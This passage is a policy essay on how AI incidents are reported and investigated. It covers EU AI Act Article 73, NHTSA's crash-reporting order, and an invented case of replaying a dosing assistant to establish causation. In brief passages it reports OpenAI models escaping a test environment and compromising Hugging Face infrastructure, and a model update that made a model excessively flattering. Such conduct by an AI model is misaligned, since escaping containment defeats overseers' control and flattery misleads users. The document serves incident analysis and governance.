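The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, adopts the counterfactual test. An incident is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". The Commission adds that it is enough if the harm would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to occur. "More probable" suggests the civil courts' 50% threshold, which is below the ATSB's 66%, but something can be "reasonably likely" at less than 50%. The Act itself requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so a provider that waited until it was more than 50% sure might report too few incidents.

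The words "in its concrete form" seem to widen the test. If a cancer patient dies this year but would otherwise have lived two more years, the death as it happened would not have occurred, even though the cancer would have been fatal anyway.

Harm can also be reportable when an AI system causes it indirectly, through a human decision. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the person is denied a loan. The Commission also lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents, and doesn't require the system to have performed worse than its maker promised. A single wrong reading would therefore seem to count as an incident, even if the software is right 95% of the time.

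The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, which could remove much of the duty to report. A provider might argue that a doctor who accepted an obviously wrong reading had made such an error. That argument is weak if the doctor simply trusted the system too much, because legislators clearly expected overreliance. Article 14 of the same Act requires providers to help users stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system.

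The credit example shows less than the medical one because a refused loan counts as one of the four harms only if it breaches fundamental rights. Even then, the Commission wants reports only of breaches that interfere with those rights significantly and "on a large scale". A scoring system that excluded people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but a single wrongful refusal probably wouldn't.

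### Deadlines and the duty to report

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or its reasonable likelihood. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
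| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The hospital or bank using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, will often find out about the harm first. Under the draft guidance, it has 24 hours to inform the provider, and must then inform the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

This arrangement usually leaves the causal judgement to the company with the most to lose from it. The maker of the TruDi surgical navigation system, for example, says no credible evidence connects its product with patients' injuries. Under a causal trigger, a company that sincerely held that view would see no need to report.

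After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples include updating the software, overwriting training data and modifying log files. This rule protects the evidence an outsider would need for a replay, but a provider that never recognises the incident may unknowingly destroy that evidence by installing an update.

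### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them a few days before that date. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

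In practice, the reporting duty in Article 73 probably starts on the later dates, although Article 73 itself is not postponed. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the delay covers only three sections of Chapter III. One of those sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, the reporting duty has no legally defined high-risk systems to cover.

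If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring model without being subject to the reporting duty, as long as the model's design did not change significantly.

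The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December.

Even once the Act is fully in force, few accidents like those in transport and trading would have to be reported under Article 73. Motor vehicles, aircraft and ships' equipment come under separate EU laws, and the 2026 amendment added machinery to that group. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not placing share orders.

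### The presence-based trigger for American cars

NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, whether or not the system contributed to it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days after learning of such a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deployed.

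Without the 30-second window, a carmaker could leave out crashes in which the system switched off or the driver took over just before impact. The crash in Katy, Texas, for example, falls within the window if the Tesla driver overrode the software within 30 seconds of hitting the house.

But a company can report only what it knows. The NTSB found after the BlueCruise crashes that this knowledge can easily be missing, because American rules don't require cars to record anything about Level 2 systems. A carmaker whose vehicles don't send it data may have to rely on a customer's complaint. NHTSA therefore warns that the numbers of reports from different companies are not comparable. Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes.

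The order also does not cover most systems that only give advice. A car that only warns its driver of a hazard has no Level 2 system, so the order does not apply to it, even if the warning was wrong or never came.

### A missed tumour under both triggers

Suppose software marks a scan as clear and a doctor accepts the result, but both have missed a tumour. A year later, the patient needs major surgery and then dies.

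Under a causal trigger, the provider has to ask what would have happened without the wrong reading. The draft guidance doesn't make clear whether the comparison is with a doctor who had no software or with a doctor whose software gave the right answer. In an invented example, the doctor would have found the tumour 70% of the time without software and 95% of the time with a correct reading. Finding it would have given the patient a 60% chance of avoiding death and a 90% chance of avoiding major surgery. If the steps are independent, multiplying them gives the probability that the harm would not have happened:

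| Comparison | Death | Major surgery |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 42% | 63% |
| Correct reading | 57% | 86% |

Only one of the four figures, 42%, is below 50%. A provider that chose that comparison could conclude that the software probably didn't cause the death, but it would still be hard to deny a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. The surgery itself might also count as serious harm, so the provider should probably report the incident whichever comparison it uses.

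The Commission's medical-imaging example illustrates causation, but providers would rarely have to report such a case under Article 73. Software that reads scans to diagnose patients is a medical device, and the Article requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A provider might have to report software that missed tumours far more often in one ethnic group, for example. The Commission's draft has only a placeholder where it was meant to give an example of a reportable incident involving a medical device.

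The manufacturer would instead report the missed tumour under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That law also makes reporting depend on causation, but it is broader because it includes incidents that might have led to serious harm.

No equivalent of the Standing General Order exists for medical AI. If regulators wrote one, a hospital would have to report every tumour that a doctor had missed on a scan the software had read, but would not have to work out any of the percentages above. The order's 30-second window would be useless, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years. The rule would have to depend on whether the software had read the scan, and the hospital would need to have kept a record of that.

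Such a rule would also cover cases where the software was right and the doctor rejected its reading. These are hard to fit into Article 73 because a correct output isn't obviously an incident or a malfunction. But the doctor may have rejected it because of alert fatigue, which investigators would want to know.

A presence-based trigger would produce many reports about software that had made no difference. As with the FDA's device reports, the totals would mean little without figures for how often hospitals used the software. However, a regulator can filter out irrelevant reports later but can't recover cases that a provider wrongly decided not to report. A presence-based trigger is therefore safer for harm that passes through a human decision, where causation is hardest to judge early on.

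### Who can compel evidence and publish findings

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest new powers. The 2026 amendment made it responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and order a company to give them access to its system or keep its records. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on non-compliance and name the parties.

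These are enforcement powers, closer to the FCA's than to the NTSB's. The AI Office opens a formal investigation when it suspects that a company has broken the Act, and it can close the case without explaining what caused the harm. It also isn't responsible for medical devices, so it wouldn't look into the missed tumour. National authorities can demand evidence too, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish an account of why an incident happened.

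Article 55 separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Commission has published a template for these reports and said that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Hugging Face incident involved automated action, so it does not show how the AI Office would handle harm from advice.

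American state laws on the most advanced AI models cover very little harm from AI advice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes expert-level help with making a biological weapon, which is advice a person has to act on, but not a wrong diagnosis. The office is to publish anonymised annual summaries rather than investigations of single cases. New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns the largest developers, sets a 72-hour deadline.

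The United States has no general federal law like Article 73. The commitments that AI companies made to the federal government in 2026 are not a substitute, because they don't give investigators the legal power to demand a company's logs.

Voluntary schemes also lack this power. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws on news reports. The OECD's definition of an incident includes harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads", so the monitor would include the missed tumour if a news outlet reported it.

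Some safety investigators can compel evidence and publish their findings, but only within their own fields. The NTSB covers transport accidents, and HSSIB covers health care in England, where it could choose to investigate a missed tumour. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a body with the same powers whose job is to explain harm from AI advice across all fields. If a bank's software wrongly advises staff to refuse a loan, a regulator may punish the bank for breaking a rule, but nobody has a duty to find out and publish why the staff believed the software.

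## How an AI incident review could test causation

A review of harm that followed AI advice could take most of its methods from transport, medical and financial inquiries. It could also put the same request to the same AI system a hundred times and count how often each answer appears, which most of those inquiries could not do. Testing the system can't show what the person would have done with different advice, so investigators would still need other evidence for that.

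The following case, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the steps. A hospital doctor asks an AI dosing assistant how much of an antibiotic to give a patient whose kidneys are failing. The assistant recommends the standard dose, which is too high for her, and the doctor prescribes it. The patient loses much of her hearing, a known effect of too much of this drug. Six weeks earlier, the assistant's supplier had released an update that instructed it to answer in one line.

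### Preserving the evidence

Investigators would have to secure several kinds of record before anyone deletes or changes them:

| Evidence | Use |
|---|---|
| The doctor's messages and the patient data sent with them | Replaying the request and checking whether the kidney results reached the assistant |
| The full output | Establishing what the assistant advised |
| The model version and settings | Replaying the request on the same system |
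| The supplier's instructions to the model, with a log of changes | Testing whether the update mattered |
| Documents and data that the assistant looked up | Giving the replay the information available on the day |
| A copy of the screen | Establishing what the doctor could see |
| Times and edits | Finding out how long the doctor took and what the doctor changed |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers most of the items on this list that concern the AI system. It proposes that incident reports include the system's exact version, its settings, the tools it used and a redacted log. Developers would keep complete logs and records of changes for investigators who asked for them. Because the paper is about agents, AI systems that act for themselves, it includes little about how a person read the output.

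In the invented case, the order form was blank until the assistant answered. The doctor signed the order eleven seconds later without changing the dose or opening the kidney results. This suggests that the doctor relied on the assistant, although the doctor may have seen the results earlier that day. Investigators should ask whether that happened before showing the doctor the log, because seeing the log could influence the doctor's memory.

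The OECD asks for much less in its template for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. A short compulsory list makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, but a report could meet its requirements and still lack what investigators need for a replay.

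The compulsory question about the system's relation to the incident is a bigger problem, because reporters must judge causation before anyone has investigated. The possible answers include "direct cause", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". The example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by AI. By that standard, merely accepting wrong advice counts as overreliance, which is the same circular reasoning that weakened some earlier findings about drivers. People can tick several answers, so a careful reporter could also choose "direct cause" for the dosing error. It would be better to ask what the system advised and what the person did, and leave the cause to investigators.

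Preserving logs can expose patients' private data and suppliers' trade secrets. Many developers delete logs early to protect privacy or save storage. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. In the example of the tumour missed for a year, the log would probably be gone.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigating or the setting is risky. Investigators could examine sensitive material on the developer's premises. Privacy is a weak reason to delete the dosing assistant's advice, since the hospital could store it with the confidential records it already keeps about the patient. Investigators could also protect trade secrets by publishing the assistant's error rate but not the model or its instructions,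 though outsiders would then find it harder to check the result.

Investigators also need to know that the supplier has given them the right model. They could compare its hash, a short code calculated from the model file, with one recorded when the supplier released the model. If the file had been altered or replaced, the hashes would differ. Ziakkas, Henneberry and Lekea (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations*, recommend hashes and version records for the AI tools that investigators use. The same precautions would suit the AI systems they investigate.

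### Replaying the request

Investigators send the recorded request to the same version of the assistant 100 times. It recommends the excessive dose in 30 replays and a safe dose in 70.

The 30% figure estimates how often the assistant would make this mistake when given this request. With 100 replays, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 40%. The figure is not the probability that the assistant gave wrong advice on the day, since the log records that it did. Nor is it the assistant's general error rate, because investigators chose this case after something had gone wrong. It does rule out the defence that the wrong answer was a rare fluke.

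Next, investigators change one thing at a time. To decide what to change, they could use the three types of cause that Ezell and colleagues distinguish:

- System factors come from how developers trained, built or instructed the AI. The one-line instruction is an example.
- Contextual factors include the task and the information available. Here, the doctor's question didn't mention the patient's kidneys, although the results were in the record sent with it.
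- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the AI handled the task, such as overlooking those results. The term doesn't imply that the AI has a human-like mind.

The replays test whether the instruction and the wording of the question help explain why the assistant overlooked the results:

| Replay | Excessive doses in 100 |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 30 |
| Without the one-line instruction | 6 |
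| With the kidney results typed into the question | 3 |

The excess share is (30 − 6) / 30 = 80% for the instruction and (30 − 3) / 30 = 90% for the doctor's wording. Both exceed the civil standard and the Australian investigators' 66%.

Replay can't determine whether either was a failing. If the supplier had told doctors that the assistant read the whole record, the doctor had no reason to retype the results. A safety board would then have good grounds to aim its recommendation at the supplier's instruction rather than the doctor's wording.

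Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause this. Investigators should also try undoing changes in groups.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators could check whether that reasoning mentions the kidney results. This is weaker evidence than changing the input and counting the results because, as Ezell and colleagues warn, the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

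Earlier investigators rarely had this option. At Midway, the NTSB could simulate the landing but not rerun it, and the car in the Philadelphia crash had saved too little camera data for a replay. The heart-risk calculator in English GPs' software was better suited to replay. It gives the same answer every time for the same inputs, so one run per patient would have been enough.

### Where replay fails

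AI models usually choose their words partly at random. Ezell and colleagues therefore want reports to include the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. With both, investigators may be able to reproduce the original answer, though large models running on shared hardware can still vary. A rare error may never reappear, and failing to reproduce it would not rule out that the assistant made it. Even if 100 replays produced no excessive doses, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

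The supplier may also have retired the model. A correct answer from its successor would not be evidence about the version the doctor used, especially if the supplier had since fixed the fault. Open models, which anyone can download, are easier to recover. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that open models and agents urgently need independent incident reporting. But the only log of an open model's advice may be on the computer of whoever ran it.

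Changed data causes a similar problem. If a hospital has corrected a guideline since the assistant consulted it, a new search would find the corrected version. Investigators need to give the model the stored original text and stop it from searching again.

Long conversations are even harder to test. Suppose the doctor had asked about the usual dose, then about frail patients, and finally, "So the standard dose is fine?" That last question would already contain the doctor's proposed answer. Investigators could keep the earlier conversation fixed and replay the last question, or reword it neutrally to see whether the assistant was merely agreeing.

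Investigators can't replay the whole conversation in the same way. If the assistant's first answer had been different, the doctor would probably have asked something else next, and no log contains those questions. Other doctors could hold the conversation from the beginning, but their questions would shape the advice too. Investigators might therefore be able to explain the last answer without knowing how much of the idea came from the assistant and how much from the doctor.

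### Testing the doctors

To find out what doctors would have done with different advice, investigators recruit 300 doctors with similar training and experience and randomly assign them to three groups of 100. Every doctor gets the same patient record and time limit. One group sees the original wrong recommendation, another sees a correct one, and the third sees none. The investigators hide the case among routine ones so that the doctors don't expect a mistake.

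| Advice shown | Doctors who prescribe the excessive dose |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 of 100 |
| None | 15 of 100 |
| Correct | 4 of 100 |

Compared with no advice, the excess share is

(40 − 15) / 40 = 62.5%.

Compared with correct advice, it is

(40 − 4) / 40 = 90%.

The 62.5% figure meets the civil standard but not the 66% threshold. It is also only a minimum, and with groups of this size the true figure could plausibly lie between 37% and 78%. The 90% figure is more secure because its plausible range, 73% to 96%, is entirely above 66%.

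A board that wants to know whether fixing the assistant would have helped should use the comparison with correct advice.

A hospital deciding whether to keep the assistant needs the replay results as well. For this patient, the assistant recommends the excessive dose 30% of the time, so the proportion of doctors who would prescribe it is

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 4% = 14.8%.

That is almost the same as the 15% who would do so without the assistant. The wrong advice probably caused this overdose, yet withdrawing the assistant would do almost nothing for similar patients, because its correct advice prevents about as many overdoses as its wrong advice causes. Removing the one-line instruction would help much more:

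0.06 × 40% + 0.94 × 4% = 6.2%.

The real figure might be higher, because doctors may check less carefully when the assistant is rarely wrong.

Evidence about the individual doctor can outweigh these averages. If the log had recorded the doctor typing the excessive dose before consulting the assistant, the advice could not have been the source of the mistake, though correct advice might still have prevented it. The blank order form and the eleven-second gap are consistent with the doctor having copied the dose.

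Recruiting 300 doctors is expensive, so investigators could run this test only for serious cases or ones likely to recur. Smaller groups would cost less, but the ranges would widen as the groups shrank, until the results could support almost any finding.

### Wording the finding

Investigators should announce their standard of proof before they run the tests, so that nobody can choose it to suit the results. They also need to estimate the probability that a safe dose would have saved the patient's hearing. Suppose a specialist puts it at 90%. If the steps are independent, the probability that a correct recommendation would have prevented the injury is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The probability that giving no advice would have prevented it is 0.625 × 0.9 = 56%.

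The case that the one-line instruction caused the injury is weaker because its causal chain has one more link. The probability that the injury would not have happened without the instruction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65%. This is enough for a civil court but just short of the 66% threshold. An agency that judges each link separately, as the Australian investigators do, could still name the instruction as a contributing factor.

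From this evidence, three bodies might write:

- Safety board: The assistant recommended a dose that was too high for a patient with failing kidneys, and the doctor prescribed it. With a correct recommendation, the doctor would probably have prescribed a safe dose. The supplier's instruction to answer in one line contributed to the wrong recommendation.
- Regulator: The supplier changed the assistant's instructions without testing the effect on dosing advice for patients with poor kidney function. It therefore failed to control a foreseeable risk.
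- Court: On the balance of probabilities, the patient would have kept her hearing if the assistant had recommended a safe dose. The supplier was negligent in releasing the update untested, and the doctor was negligent in not checking the kidney results. The supplier is 70% at fault and the hospital, as the doctor's employer, 30%.

The regulator could reach its finding without testing any doctors, because it only has to establish a breach. The court also has to establish causation, but its 70/30 split can't be derived from the experiments. The patient's lawyers could argue that 60 of 100 doctors avoided the excessive dose despite the wrong advice, and the hospital could reply that 40 competent doctors made the same mistake. The court would have to decide how careful a doctor should be.

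The safety board doesn't mention overreliance in its finding. The experiment shows that wrong advice changed doctors' decisions, but not that the doctors trusted the assistant more than its record justified.

The board would direct its main recommendation to the supplier, which can remove the instruction and test future updates on patients with poor kidney function. The board could also ask the hospital to display the kidney results beside the recommended dose. Investigators could try that screen on another group of doctors before recommending it, as they had used replay to test removing the instruction.

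A no-blame review can still identify the supplier's instruction as a factor, as the board's finding does, and a regulator or court could act separately. But critics could fairly object that the review shields the supplier if the supplier can also keep its evidence from regulators and courts. Witnesses may not speak freely without protection, but investigators can get logs without offering any if the law requires the supplier to hand them over. The rules could therefore protect what the doctor and the supplier's engineers tell investigators, while leaving the logs and replay results available to courts.

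### Harm too small for a case review

Some advice, such as the wrong heart-risk scores, harms many patients even though no one can prove that it harmed any particular one. A case review can't establish this kind of harm.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing a single incident from looking for patterns across many, and describes AI incident analysis as still "nascent". It also cites researchers who have used public databases to study recurring harms. But those databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports, which rarely include the logs needed to find causes.

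Replay could connect the two approaches. After the dosing case, investigators could replay 1,000 stored requests about patients with poor kidney function, with and without the one-line instruction, and count the excessive doses. They could then check those patients' records for injuries. To measure the effect on doctors, a hospital could introduce the assistant on randomly chosen wards first and compare prescribing errors. The review of a single injury would still be useful, because statisticians could learn from it which patients and which error to look for.

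### Who would carry out the review

No current proposal quite fits the dosing case. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU law doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results of their own investigations. Much of the American debate in 2026 followed the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve advice.

Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated that incident. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of their investigation "terrifying". A letter published by an American congressman's office (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. An investigator without legal powers would face the same difficulty if the dosing assistant's supplier refused to cooperate.

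GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says recent voluntary investigations produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. It recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules specifying what data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so. The brief also proposes a trial of safe harbours, which protect companies from some consequences if they report early and candidly. A trial is sensible because overly broad protection would let companies avoid accountability, as critics of no-blame reviews fear.

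Other proposals concentrate on the investigating body:

- Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports a call for a federal agency modelled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony.
- DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports on a bill in Congress introduced amid a series of technology outages.
- *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation by The Future Society, a policy organisation, for a legal right of access to incident data.
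- Utah's proposed framework would ask companies in its AI testing scheme to pledge to publish investigation findings, according to StateScoop.

The pledge would make findings public but would not give anyone the power to obtain a log. A power to compel evidence matters more for replay, since investigators can't rerun a model if its supplier withholds it.

The investigator's independence also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation benefits from separating airlines, regulators and investigators, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The White House has so far concentrated on disclosure. Its AI task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Such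 reports could alert an investigator to an incident, but the investigator would still have to examine it.

An agency set up to investigate escaped models would know how to replay the dosing assistant, but not necessarily how to test doctors or judge what they should have noticed. A health investigator such as England's HSSIB has the opposite strengths. The dosing case would need both, so the health investigator could keep the inquiry, with a legal right to replay the supplier's model and technical staff on loan from an AI agency.
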